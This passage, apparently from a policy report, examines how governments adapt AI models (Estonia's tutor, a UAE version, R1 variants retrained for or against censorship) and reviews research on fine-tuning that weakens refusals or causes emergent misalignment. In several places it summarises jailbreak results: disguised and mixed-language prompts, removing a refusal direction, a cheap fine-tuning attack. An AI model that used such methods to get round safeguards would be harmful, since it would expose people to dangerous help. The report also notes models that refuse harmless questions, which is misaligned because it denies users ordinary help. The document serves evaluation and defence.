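- People should have easy access to reliable information that is critical to their safety.
- Localisation will not override the binding rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave. One of these, the objective point of view, is the basis for the promise that a local version may change its tone but not the balance of facts.
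- Each notice of a legally required omission will identify the type of information and the reason, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI will also mark anything it adds.

The promise about additions matters because a government that cannot get a fact removed could ask for its own paragraph to be added beside it. If that paragraph is unmarked, it may mislead readers more than leaving the fact out would.

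These are good rules, but how they apply depends largely on who counts as the provider. If several people in one country ask who owns a disputed island, a citizen using ordinary ChatGPT should get a balanced account. Only the red lines protect a civil servant using a version built for the government, or a citizen using a ministry's own chatbot, even if it runs on the same model. A pupil using a school version could be in either group. OpenAI calls its Estonian pilot a localised version of ChatGPT, but it supplies the model through an education programme, not directly to consumers.

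OpenAI's dividing line is based on who provides the service, although whether an answer deceives anyone depends on who reads it and what they know about its source. Treating government tools differently is reasonable in some cases, because an official drafting a speech needs the government's position and knows whose position it is. But a company's press office needs the same freedom. The official might also use the tool to brief a minister, who could mistake the government's own line for independent information. The risk is even greater if the government later opens the tool to the public.

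The ban on manipulation might close part of this gap, since OpenAI could interpret it to cover any public chatbot that passes off a contested claim as fact. But the localisation policy does not define manipulation, so customers and users have to trust OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI has a financial interest in keeping some of these customers happy. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment vehicle backed by the Abu Dhabi conglomerate G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that the UAE could be crucial to OpenAI's efforts to raise another $50 billion. This does not show that OpenAI has bent a rule, but it is a good reason to want a clearer one. OpenAI could extend its promises on facts and omissions to every service that the public uses, under any brand.

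### Estonia's tutor

Estonia's version of ChatGPT is the best-documented case. The national programme, AI Leap, wanted an app that would make students do their own thinking, so the change has little to do with politics. Apolitical, a website for public servants, gives the example of a student who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time.

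The app answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and keeps its answers short. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as whether it helps students plan and asks them to explain their reasoning. The team continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it fails. This is more useful than a general promise to respect local teaching, because outsiders can ask which criteria the app failed and what the team did about it.

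Much of the adaptation seems to need no access to the weights. In *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Thian interviewed the programme's head, Ivo Visak, whose own staff refine the system instructions and the platform's behaviour in response to feedback. Visak also wants safety advice to fit the country, so that a student in danger is given Estonia's emergency number, 112, and not the American 911. Estonian law treats students' chats as private correspondence, so teachers cannot read them without consent. This protects students but also stops teachers from routinely checking the chats for bad answers.

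The pilot covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Its budget was €4 million, or around €160 a person, which included teacher training and research as well as the app. Students got access in late January 2026, after parliament created a legal basis for using AI in lessons. By March, according to Apolitical, 7,700 had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, which is less than a fifth of the students with access.

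Early testers liked being asked questions, but later feedback was less positive. OpenAI described the Estonian project in a report it released in November with *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the results of a survey of 182 users. Their average satisfaction was 3.07 out of 5, and the net promoter score was −27.5, meaning that the percentage who would not recommend the product was 27.5 points higher than the percentage who would warmly recommend it.

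This does not prove that the adaptation failed, because a tutor that won't write the essay is bound to annoy some students, and 182 people are a small share of the users. Park reports that OpenAI does not treat satisfaction or usage as evidence of learning and advises governments to insist on independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, but OpenAI's November report contained no measured learning results.

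Estonia has expanded the programme anyway. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, said the plan for September 2026 covered 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers and included vocational schools. Eurydice, the EU's education information network, reported in November that the expansion covers general and vocational education in the current school year.

Dependence on a foreign supplier remains a concern even in this friendly case. The programme commissioned an assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which identified 12 risks, according to AI Leap's summary. One is "value drift", meaning that an app controlled by an outside company might convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that the supplier might raise prices. But the assessment also lists the risk that an app built with Estonia's own expertise and infrastructure would be worse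 and less secure. A country can reasonably accept some dependence in return for a better model, if it can still test the app and leave the supplier.

### The Emirati government version

Albergotti's report on the Emirati government's version of ChatGPT appeared the day OpenAI published its policy. People familiar with the project said the chatbot would accommodate the country's language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. Only one source, who was anonymous, said the UAE wanted it to follow the monarchy's political line. That describes what the customer hoped for and is not evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply it. The details were still under discussion.

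The ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits an answer. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content and is told that the request breaks local law. That user learns that there is information to look for elsewhere, but users of the government version have no assurance that they will be told when an answer is withheld.

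The partners' announcements since then have been more mundane. A senior official said that the partnership with Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, began early in the year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). On 2 November Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, a UAE state news agency text published in Gulf News, describes a project to put a set of government policies and regulations into a form that software can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications against them. Stanciuc says the first pilot, on food imports, is already running.

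Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decisions. This is a sound way to apply local law because an importer who gets a wrong answer can ask which rule produced it. An answer from a model fine-tuned on thousands of old permit decisions would be much harder to trace.

The agency's text doesn't mention a localised ChatGPT or a political line. The idea may have been dropped, or work on it may be continuing in private. A separate five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. The question of what those models may say will therefore come up again, and it will affect many more people than the officials who check food imports.

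### Checking a customer's training data

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training set before training begins. Usually a classifier or another language model reads the examples and flags those that break the rules. When OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it said it would check the data with its moderation filter and a checker built on GPT-4. The developer can then reject the whole file or ask the customer to remove the flagged examples.

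Checking examples one by one has known limits, because training on the whole set can have effects that no single example reveals. The tenancy questions in the earlier toy model would all rightly pass, yet training on them weakened the model's refusals on nerve agents. The provider therefore has to test the finished model as well. It can give the same harmful prompts to the original and tuned versions, compare how often each refuses, and withhold the tuned version if its refusal rate has fallen too far. These tests cover only the kinds of prompt the provider tried, so filters, monitoring and the provider's ability to withdraw a model still matter after launch.

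Standard checks are also poor at detecting political bias. A classifier that looks for weapons and abuse is unlikely to flag 500 polite answers stating that a disputed border runs along the river. Somebody who knows the region has to read a sample of the examples, and the provider should ask about contested subjects on which the customer didn't request a change. This is slow, but a national government is an unusually important customer, and its chatbot can wait a few weeks.

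### Which route for which request

A sensible rule is to use the route that hands over the least, and to move down the table only when a test shows that route isn't good enough. The ministry should be able to show the answers that failed the test. A need for sovereignty may justify local servers or a second supplier, but it does not explain why the model needs retraining.

For the dialect request, the ministry should start with instructions and an agreed glossary. If native speakers still find the answers stilted, the developer can fine-tune the model on local writing. Customer-run fine-tuning makes sense where the ministry has good examples it can share and the developer lacks speakers of the dialect.

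A model used for legal advice should retrieve the law from documents. If it is trained on this year's tax rules, it may still output them without caveats next year, even if they have changed, and nobody can correct a tax rate directly in the weights. Fine-tuning might help the model use the retrieved law well.

Filters suit the omission request, provided they show a notice when they block an answer. Operators need to monitor their errors because prohibited material is rare, so even an accurate filter can block more lawful answers than banned ones. Suppose one question in 1,000 would lead to a banned answer, and a filter catches 95% of banned answers while wrongly blocking 1% of lawful ones. In a million questions, it would block 950 banned answers and 9,990 lawful ones. The notice lets users complain about those mistakes, and the operator can correct the filter the same day. A model trained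 to omit the material might do so without telling users, and nobody could list everything it had learned to leave out.

In the acceptable version of the political-line request, the model finds the government's statement, attributes it to the government and sets it beside other accounts. This needs only retrieval and an instruction, and the developer should not train it into the model. The developer should also read the instructions that the ministry writes later, since one edited sentence could turn the attributed position back into a statement of fact.

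The weapons request is unacceptable as the ministry framed it, whichever method the developer uses. For the narrower list of protective work, adjusting the developer's filters to allow the agreed topics may be enough. If the model still refuses legitimate questions about detecting nerve agents, the developer can fine-tune a separate copy on its own servers, then retest whether that copy refuses to help make weapons.

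## Open-weight models already adapted to local rules

Companies have used open weights to adapt one model in opposite political directions. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. By September, the American companies Perplexity and Microsoft had each retrained R1 to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors, while Huawei and Zhejiang University had jointly retrained it to censor more. R1 is old now, but the comparison is unusually clean because all three projects started from the same 671 billion weights.

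### What R1 did before anyone changed it

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on some subjects it skips that step. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models treated as safe. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them, so counting only refusals would miss nearly all of the censorship. It gave the rest stock answers favouring the Chinese government, for instance that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

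How much censorship a user encounters depends on the task and the host. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate sensitive articles rather than answer questions about them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics. R1's answers differed significantly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not.

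The table shows what the three makers did and reported. The results for the two American versions come from their model cards, Perplexity's *R1 1776* and Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. Huawei published its figures on WeChat, and Reuters reported them in an article that The Standard ran as *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
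| Maker and date | Perplexity, February 2025 | Microsoft, April 2025 | Huawei and Zhejiang University, September 2025 |
| Aim | Remove Chinese political censorship | Remove the censorship and refuse more harmful requests | Block political and other content that Chinese rules forbid |
| Training data | 40,000 multilingual prompts on about 300 censored topics | About 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples | Chinese and English safety examples; no size given |
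| Maker's test | Over 1,000 multilingual examples | 3,300 blocked prompts in 11 languages; 320 harmful requests | 14 types of threat, plain and disguised |
| Maker's result | Censorship gone; reasoning on a par with R1 | Answered 99.3% of blocked prompts; fewer harmful answers than R1 or R1 1776 | Blocked nearly 100% of plain prompts, 40% of disguised ones, 83% overall; under 1% loss of ability |

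### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, named its version after the year of American independence. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. The model card describes no test of whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

The censorship was gone from R1 1776's English answers. Naseh and colleagues sent the model all 10,030 of their prompts through Perplexity's own service and got no refusals or stock answers. But *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found the Chinese-language answers largely unaltered. The model still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and dismissed well-documented human rights abuses in Xinjiang as false accusations.

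A fault in the live service may explain part of this. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined two copies of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. One copy stored each weight in 16 bits. The other was quantised to 8 bits, a common form of compression that makes a model cheaper to run. Their software prompts a model to list subjects it avoids, checks whether it refuses them, and uses each confirmed subject to look for more. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics and would not explain what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The 16-bit copy refused none of the ten.

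One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the fault by 8 April 2025, about a month after China Media Project published its results. Rager and colleagues did not trace the cause, but it could be rounding. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.400 to 0.403, and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.01, both values become 0.40 and the change is lost. An operator therefore has to test the exact copy it will serve.

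An uncensored answer can also be wrong. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of their prompts, coaxed the original R1 into answering them, and asked two AI judges whether its answers or R1 1776's were more accurate. One judge preferred the original R1 in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that he had only signed. The researchers were promoting their own alternative to retraining, and their comparison does not give an error rate. Still, Perplexity had promised "unbiased, accurate, and factual information", and its published test measured evasion rather than accuracy.

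### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft wanted R1 to refuse fewer questions about China and more about weapons and crime. It took 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training set, and wrote the prompts on biased topics itself. R1 then generated the reasoning and final answers for both sets, according to the catalogue entry for Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. This suggests that R1 already had most of the suppressed knowledge.

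Training a model on R1's output saves a lot of writing, but it risks copying R1's slant. Bespoke Labs, a Californian start-up, had trained a model this way a few months earlier. When China Media Project asked that model about Taiwan, its answer recommended keeping an open mind, then described the island as Chinese territory.

Microsoft's tests would not reliably catch such an answer. They measured the share of previously blocked prompts that got a response, and how relevant the response was on a scale from 0 to 4. (The card's summary describes the model as "blocking" 99.3% of samples, but this must be a slip, because the metric counts unblocked samples.) An answer that fluently repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan could score well on both measures. This may be why R1 1776 matched the Microsoft model's 99.3% even though China Media Project had found propaganda in its Chinese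 answers.

Perplexity reported that its training had no effect on core reasoning, but Microsoft found that R1 1776 did significantly worse than the original model on a test of school mathematics in Chinese.

MAI-DS-R1 complied with harmful requests less often than either R1 or R1 1776. Microsoft trained it on proper refusals alongside the new answers, the precaution suggested by the toy model of tenancy questions. The result is good evidence that a developer can reduce a model's refusals on political topics while increasing its refusals of dangerous requests. However, the model card has no results for a version trained only on the political examples, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether those examples weakened the other refusals before the safety examples strengthened them.

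Microsoft also warns operators that the model's answers on Chinese politics may break local law. Few operators now face that problem. According to the *MAI DS R1* listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, no provider there has served the model since 12 December 2025.

### Huawei and Zhejiang University's DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Zhejiang University and Huawei based the training examples for DeepSeek-R1-Safe on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", according to their page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*. The examples contain safe replies and the reasoning that leads to them. The team used supervised training, then reinforcement learning, and published the weights. Running the model requires at least eight Huawei servers. The page gives no scores, so every published figure comes from Huawei's WeChat post.

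The best-known figure is easy to misread as a score for political topics alone. Reuters' opening sentence describes Huawei's DeepSeek model as nearly 100% successful in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, but the test result it then quotes also covers toxic speech and incitement to crime. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) mentions 14 types of threat in all. Huawei's reported results include no separate score for politics.

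When testers hid the same requests in role play, invented scenarios or coded text, the success rate fell to 40%. The overall score of 83% therefore depends heavily on how many such prompts a tester includes. If the test contained only plain and disguised prompts, with scores of 100% and 40%, about 72% of them would have to be plain to average 83%. An even split would give 70%. Huawei also reported that its model beat the original R1 and a large Qwen model by 8–15% under the same conditions. Whether Huawei meant percent or percentage points, the original R1 must have scored between 68% and 77%, so it already blocked most of what the test contained before the retraining.

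The 40% figure is a problem for a censor, because many people who want to discuss a forbidden subject will learn to disguise the question. It is just as much a problem for anyone who hoped the same training would stop requests for explosives.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) had already used the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe for a different version in March, so readers who look the model up will need to check who made it.

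### Three makers, three marking schemes

None of the three projects needed DeepSeek's consent, because its licence allows anyone to modify the model. Reuters found no sign that DeepSeek was involved even in the Chinese project.

Each maker also graded its own model by its own standard for a good answer. A frank account of the Tiananmen protests counts as a success for Perplexity and Microsoft and as a failure for Huawei. The scores of 99.3% and "nearly 100%" both mean that a model did what its maker wanted, so they can't be used to rank the two models. A buyer would need to ask every model the same questions and score separately whether it answers, whether the answer is true, and whose side it takes. Outsiders have tested R1 1776 in some of these ways, with mixed results. Almost all the published scores for the other two models come from their makers.

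### National models on Chinese weights

Several countries have built their own models from Chinese open-weight models. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested a number of these for Chinese influence, working for China Media Project with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. They generally asked each question three times, in several languages. Tests this small can show that a model sometimes behaves in a certain way, but not how often.

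Malaysia's NurAI is the most thoroughly described of these models. Zetrix AI, a company that operates government services online, built it on DeepSeek's V3 model with technical help from DeepSeek. It gives advice on Islamic law, using material from South-East Asian scholars, and users can set their location to Malaysia, Indonesia or elsewhere. The adaptation affects values as well as language. When asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on LGBT rights, the model gave an answer that emphasised the community's suffering, but its answers in Malay and Indonesian urged LGBT people to "turn towards Allah" and reform. An English question from someone who wanted to protect their rights as an LGBT person also got the religious answer.

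NurAI also kept some of DeepSeek's positions on China. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", but when the testers added a stray apostrophe to "its", it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. One well-known trick for extracting dangerous information failed on NurAI, but another produced a full answer about the ingredients of cyanide. ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model Kimi all refused the same request.

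In India, the AI company Krutrim offered a version of R1 that answered questions about China in detail. When China Media Project asked about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the service replied that it did not have "a fully formed response". The testers had access only to the service, so the evasion may come from retrained weights or from a separate filter. According to China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025), a second Indian company advertised DeepSeek's model as India's first "sovereign" AI. The company secured its users' data on its own servers but left the model unaltered, and the model's answers implied that parts of the Himalayas that India claims are Chinese.

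A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5. Colville and colleagues asked the model about UAE abuses in Yemeni prisons. In English it gave the facts, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and added that the government denied any wrongdoing. Someone may have deliberately trained it to do this, or it may have picked up the difference from Arabic news coverage.

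The Japanese case is much less likely to be intentional. Japan's economy ministry gave Abeja, which also builds on Qwen2.5, grants of 100 million yen to develop new models. The testers asked Abeja's model about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyus. When they included the Chinese name, the model described the islands as inalienable Chinese territory.

China Media Project blames such leftovers partly on the cost of retraining, but cost is probably a smaller obstacle than that suggests. Votee, a Hong Kong company, says it trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000 (Gordon, 2026, *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*), an amount a national government can afford. Another obstacle, according to Colville and colleagues, is that most developers don't know enough about China to recognise its government's positions when a model repeats them, though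 a ministry could hire a few people who do.

### How far this carries over to closed models

Unlike with R1, a government that wants one of the strongest closed models to follow its political line has to persuade the developer. Some governments may prefer instead to commission a model from a foreign developer. In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released an Arabic model that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, had built for it.

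The same training would probably work on a closed model, and a few thousand examples can be enough to shift a model's opinions. Fortune (2026) describes a study that further trained Llama 2 13B, a small older model from Meta, on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The researchers picked Llama 2 because it had seen almost no Chinese state media, so a model with more varied knowledge of China might move less. They also found that several closed models, including versions of Claude and GPT-4, could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. A model can reproduce a phrase without endorsing it, but developers of closed models can't assume that theirs are free of state propaganda.

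R1 is a poorer guide to what would happen to a closed model's safeguards. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o as of May 2024. Microsoft improved on that, but this does not show that a political adaptation would preserve much stronger refusals in a model that could give far more dangerous help if they failed.

Closed models are also harder for outsiders to check. Rager and colleagues could compare R1 1776 in two formats because Perplexity had published the weights. Their method also requires the tester to write the first words of the model's answer. Anthropic's interface allowed this at the time, but those of OpenAI, Google and xAI did not. If a developer adapts a closed model for a government, they may be the only ones able to run the original and adapted versions side by side.

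## Checking what else the adaptation changed

A ministry that fine-tunes a model on tenancy law will naturally check the model's answers on that subject. But the training can also weaken the model's refusals of requests about weapons, as in the earlier toy model, or change its answers about a minority that no training example mentioned. Researchers have compared hundreds of models before and after fine-tuning to look for such side effects.

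### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported the finding in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, then gave it 330 harmful requests. The share of responses that their automatic judge gave its worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama 2, a small open-weight model, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A deliberate attack that cost less than $0.20 raised GPT-3.5's rate to 88.8%.

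Those models are obsolete, and newer results vary a great deal. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Alpaca and a similar data set, five times for each combination of model and data set. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially every time. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised compliance in Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4% with only 100 Alpaca examples. That training also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%, so it damaged much more than refusals. When the team trained an adapter instead of all the weights, compliance fell to 2.4%, but training an adapter on 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

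Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment for localisation in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English, translated them into eight other languages and used them to fine-tune six small models. They tested 357 models, including repeat runs and variations, on 440 harmful requests. Google's smallest Gemma model complied with 30% of the English requests before fine-tuning, 66% after fine-tuning in English and 77% after fine-tuning in Hindi. Gentler training settings reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The smallest Qwen model complied less often after fine-tuning, perhaps because the training had damaged it generally.

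After training in Portuguese, a larger Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language as before. But training this model in languages other than English generally made it comply less often with harmful requests in English, so an English-only test could have missed the problem.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). They followed four models through five passes over each training set, because practitioners usually keep the version that has learned the task best. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two and then less common again. Both models with 8 billion weights ended with about the same rate of harmful answers as they started with, and only the smallest model got worse on average.

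Adaptation has also had mixed effects on the safety of published medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can clearly weaken a model's refusals, but nobody can predict by how much just from knowing that the data is harmless. Most of the recent experiments on refusals used models with 8 billion weights or fewer. A licensed frontier model might retain its refusals better, but its developer should have to show that it does.

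### Why refusals are easy to disturb

One explanation is that refusals depend too heavily on the first few words of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2's chat version began 96% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when they made each response start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful answers by changing only the opening, because the model then continues the refusal. In their test with harmful examples, fine-tuning changed the opening words most. Harmless examples might have a similar effect, since nearly all of them begin with a direct answer.

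Newer safety training may have more effect beyond the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did between the 20th and 100th tokens.

Another explanation is that refusal may depend largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity, which a small change to the weights could disturb by accident. That activity is a long list of numbers at each step, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that one direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. The models answered many harmful requests when the researchers removed it, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list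 the health benefits of yoga.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, though these share a common core. A tuned model might therefore keep its refusals on one subject and lose them on another. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a request as harmful and refusing it are separate mechanisms.

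Guo and colleagues' results fit that separation. After harmless training, the model still contained the signal for refusal, but a signal for answering outweighed it. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into the tuned model restored 97% of the original preference for refusing.

The third explanation is forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned earlier. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and adapts existing methods for preventing it. Fraser and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Training a model on its own answers to the Alpaca questions, which taught it nothing new, reduced its safety much less than training it on the original answers. But "forgetting" may be too strong if the refusal signal survives. These explanations are compatible, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists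 several more.

The training questions matter as well as the answers. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions they had previously refused. This could greatly weaken refusals of harmful requests, whereas ordinary harmless data did little damage in their tests. The weakening occurred only when the change in behaviour was large and the model could not simply learn a narrow exception. Models initially refused questions from two training sets about equally often, but compliance with harmful requests after training was 69% for one set and 5% for the other.

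This is awkward for the ministry, whose model declines half of all tenancy questions. Before training, the ministry can run the original model on the training questions and count the refusals. A high count is a good reason to include safety examples from the start, though it doesn't prove that the training will do damage.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can change how a model behaves outside the task it was trained on. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The intent implied by the examples therefore mattered more than the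 code itself.

Better pretraining doesn't seem to prevent this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models, some of which started out much better behaved than others, and all four became misaligned after narrow training on bad advice. One trained to give risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity".

Few ministries would train a chatbot on bad financial advice, but some might train it to assert things it otherwise treats as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) did this by training Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open-weight model, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, none of them harmful in themselves. As the mathematics answers became more clearly wrong, the share of misaligned answers the model gave to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%.

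The team then changed one fact about current events at a time, which is closer to what a government might request. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to measure how strongly the model still represented the true version after training it to output the false one. Across 12 facts, the models that still represented the truth most strongly misbehaved most (a correlation of 0.96 on one test and 0.77 on another). Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of the training examples.

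Suppose a ministry trains a model to state that a disputed border runs along the river, although this contradicts the model's other knowledge. The experiment suggests that the model could become less trustworthy on unrelated subjects. When the training material made the false fact part of a coherent story, the model absorbed it more deeply, and it misbehaved less for 11 of the 12 facts. A ministry could therefore get a better-behaved model by embedding the falsehood more deeply, but this would be worse for citizens who ask about the border.

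The problem could also affect accurate updates, because a tax rate that parliament changed last month contradicts the model's knowledge just as a false claim does. This is another reason to supply current law through retrieval.

Training a model on factually defensible answers with a political slant can shift its views on other subjects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with factually defensible, right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The data passed moderation. After training, the model's answers also moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects outside the training data. When the researchers asked what it thought about particular social groups, 28% of its answers were extreme, compared with none from the original model. Training on left-leaning answers moved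 the model to the left, and one of its responses argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point, so an ordinary check of ability would have missed these changes.

When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the model's instructions instead, its answers moved in the same direction, but by much less. This supports the approach recommended earlier for the political-line request, in which the model retrieves the government's position and attributes it to the government. Attribution also keeps the statement true, so the model does not have to contradict what it has learned. Nobody seems to have tested whether attribution prevents the wider damage. The experiments used small, concentrated data sets that a real adaptation might dilute, but the effect Graham and colleagues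 found persisted when they mixed in ordinary data, so dilution may not solve the problem.

### A before-and-after test

Before training begins, the developer should save an exact copy of the original model, along with its instructions, filters and settings. Testers then give the original and adapted versions the same questions under the same conditions. The adapted version must be the exact copy that the public will use, because the fault in Perplexity's R1 1776 appeared only after compression. Testers should run it once with its filters, to see what users will get, and once without them, because a good filter can hide damage to the model.

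| Area | What to ask | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harms | Requests for help with weapons, major cyberattacks, terrorism and persecution, plus harmless questions that resemble them | Giving harmful help, or refusing a harmless question |
| Factual accuracy | Settled facts inside and outside the subject of the training, and disputed claims | A false answer, or a disputed claim that the model states as fact |
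| Treatment of minorities | Open questions about each group, and requests that differ only in the group they mention | Hostile generalisations, or worse help for one group |
| Intended change | Dialect, current law or whatever the customer requested | No improvement, or a change beyond the agreed scope |

Testers should ask every question in both English and the local language, and native speakers should check the questions and a sample of the answers. Some prompts should mix the two languages, as many people do in conversation. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time.

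The local-language results need to meet a minimum standard as well as be compared with the original model's, because that model may already be weak in the language. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages but only 43.9% in languages with little training data. A model that refuses 44% of such requests both before and after adaptation would pass the comparison but still be unfit for a public service.

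A control helps to explain any change the test finds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, along with refusals, ability and coherence, before and after fine-tuning, and pairs each suspect training set with a matched harmless one. The ministry's developer could likewise train another copy on neutral text in the same language. If both copies get worse, the cause is probably the training process, and if only the ministry's copy does, it is probably the content of the training data. The developer should also compare the control with the original model, because "neutral" data can have a slant. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, even balanced economics answers moved the model to the right.

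Automatic judges make such a large test practical, but they make odd mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. Their judge marked many of those answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. People should therefore read every changed answer to the severe-harm questions, without knowing which version produced it.

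### What the numbers can show

Suppose the testers ask 500 severe-harm questions. The original model refuses 495 of them and the adapted model refuses 470. The refusal rate has fallen by only 5 percentage points, from 99% to 94%, but the number of harmful questions the model answers has risen sixfold, from 5 to 30.

To judge how much of this could be chance, the testers should compare the two versions question by question. Say that 27 questions went from refused to answered and 2 went the other way. The calculation is:

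- Drop: (27 − 2) / 500 = 5 percentage points
- Standard error: √(27 + 2 − 25²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.05 percentage points
- 95% confidence interval: 5 ± 1.96 × 1.05, or about 2.9 to 7.1 percentage points

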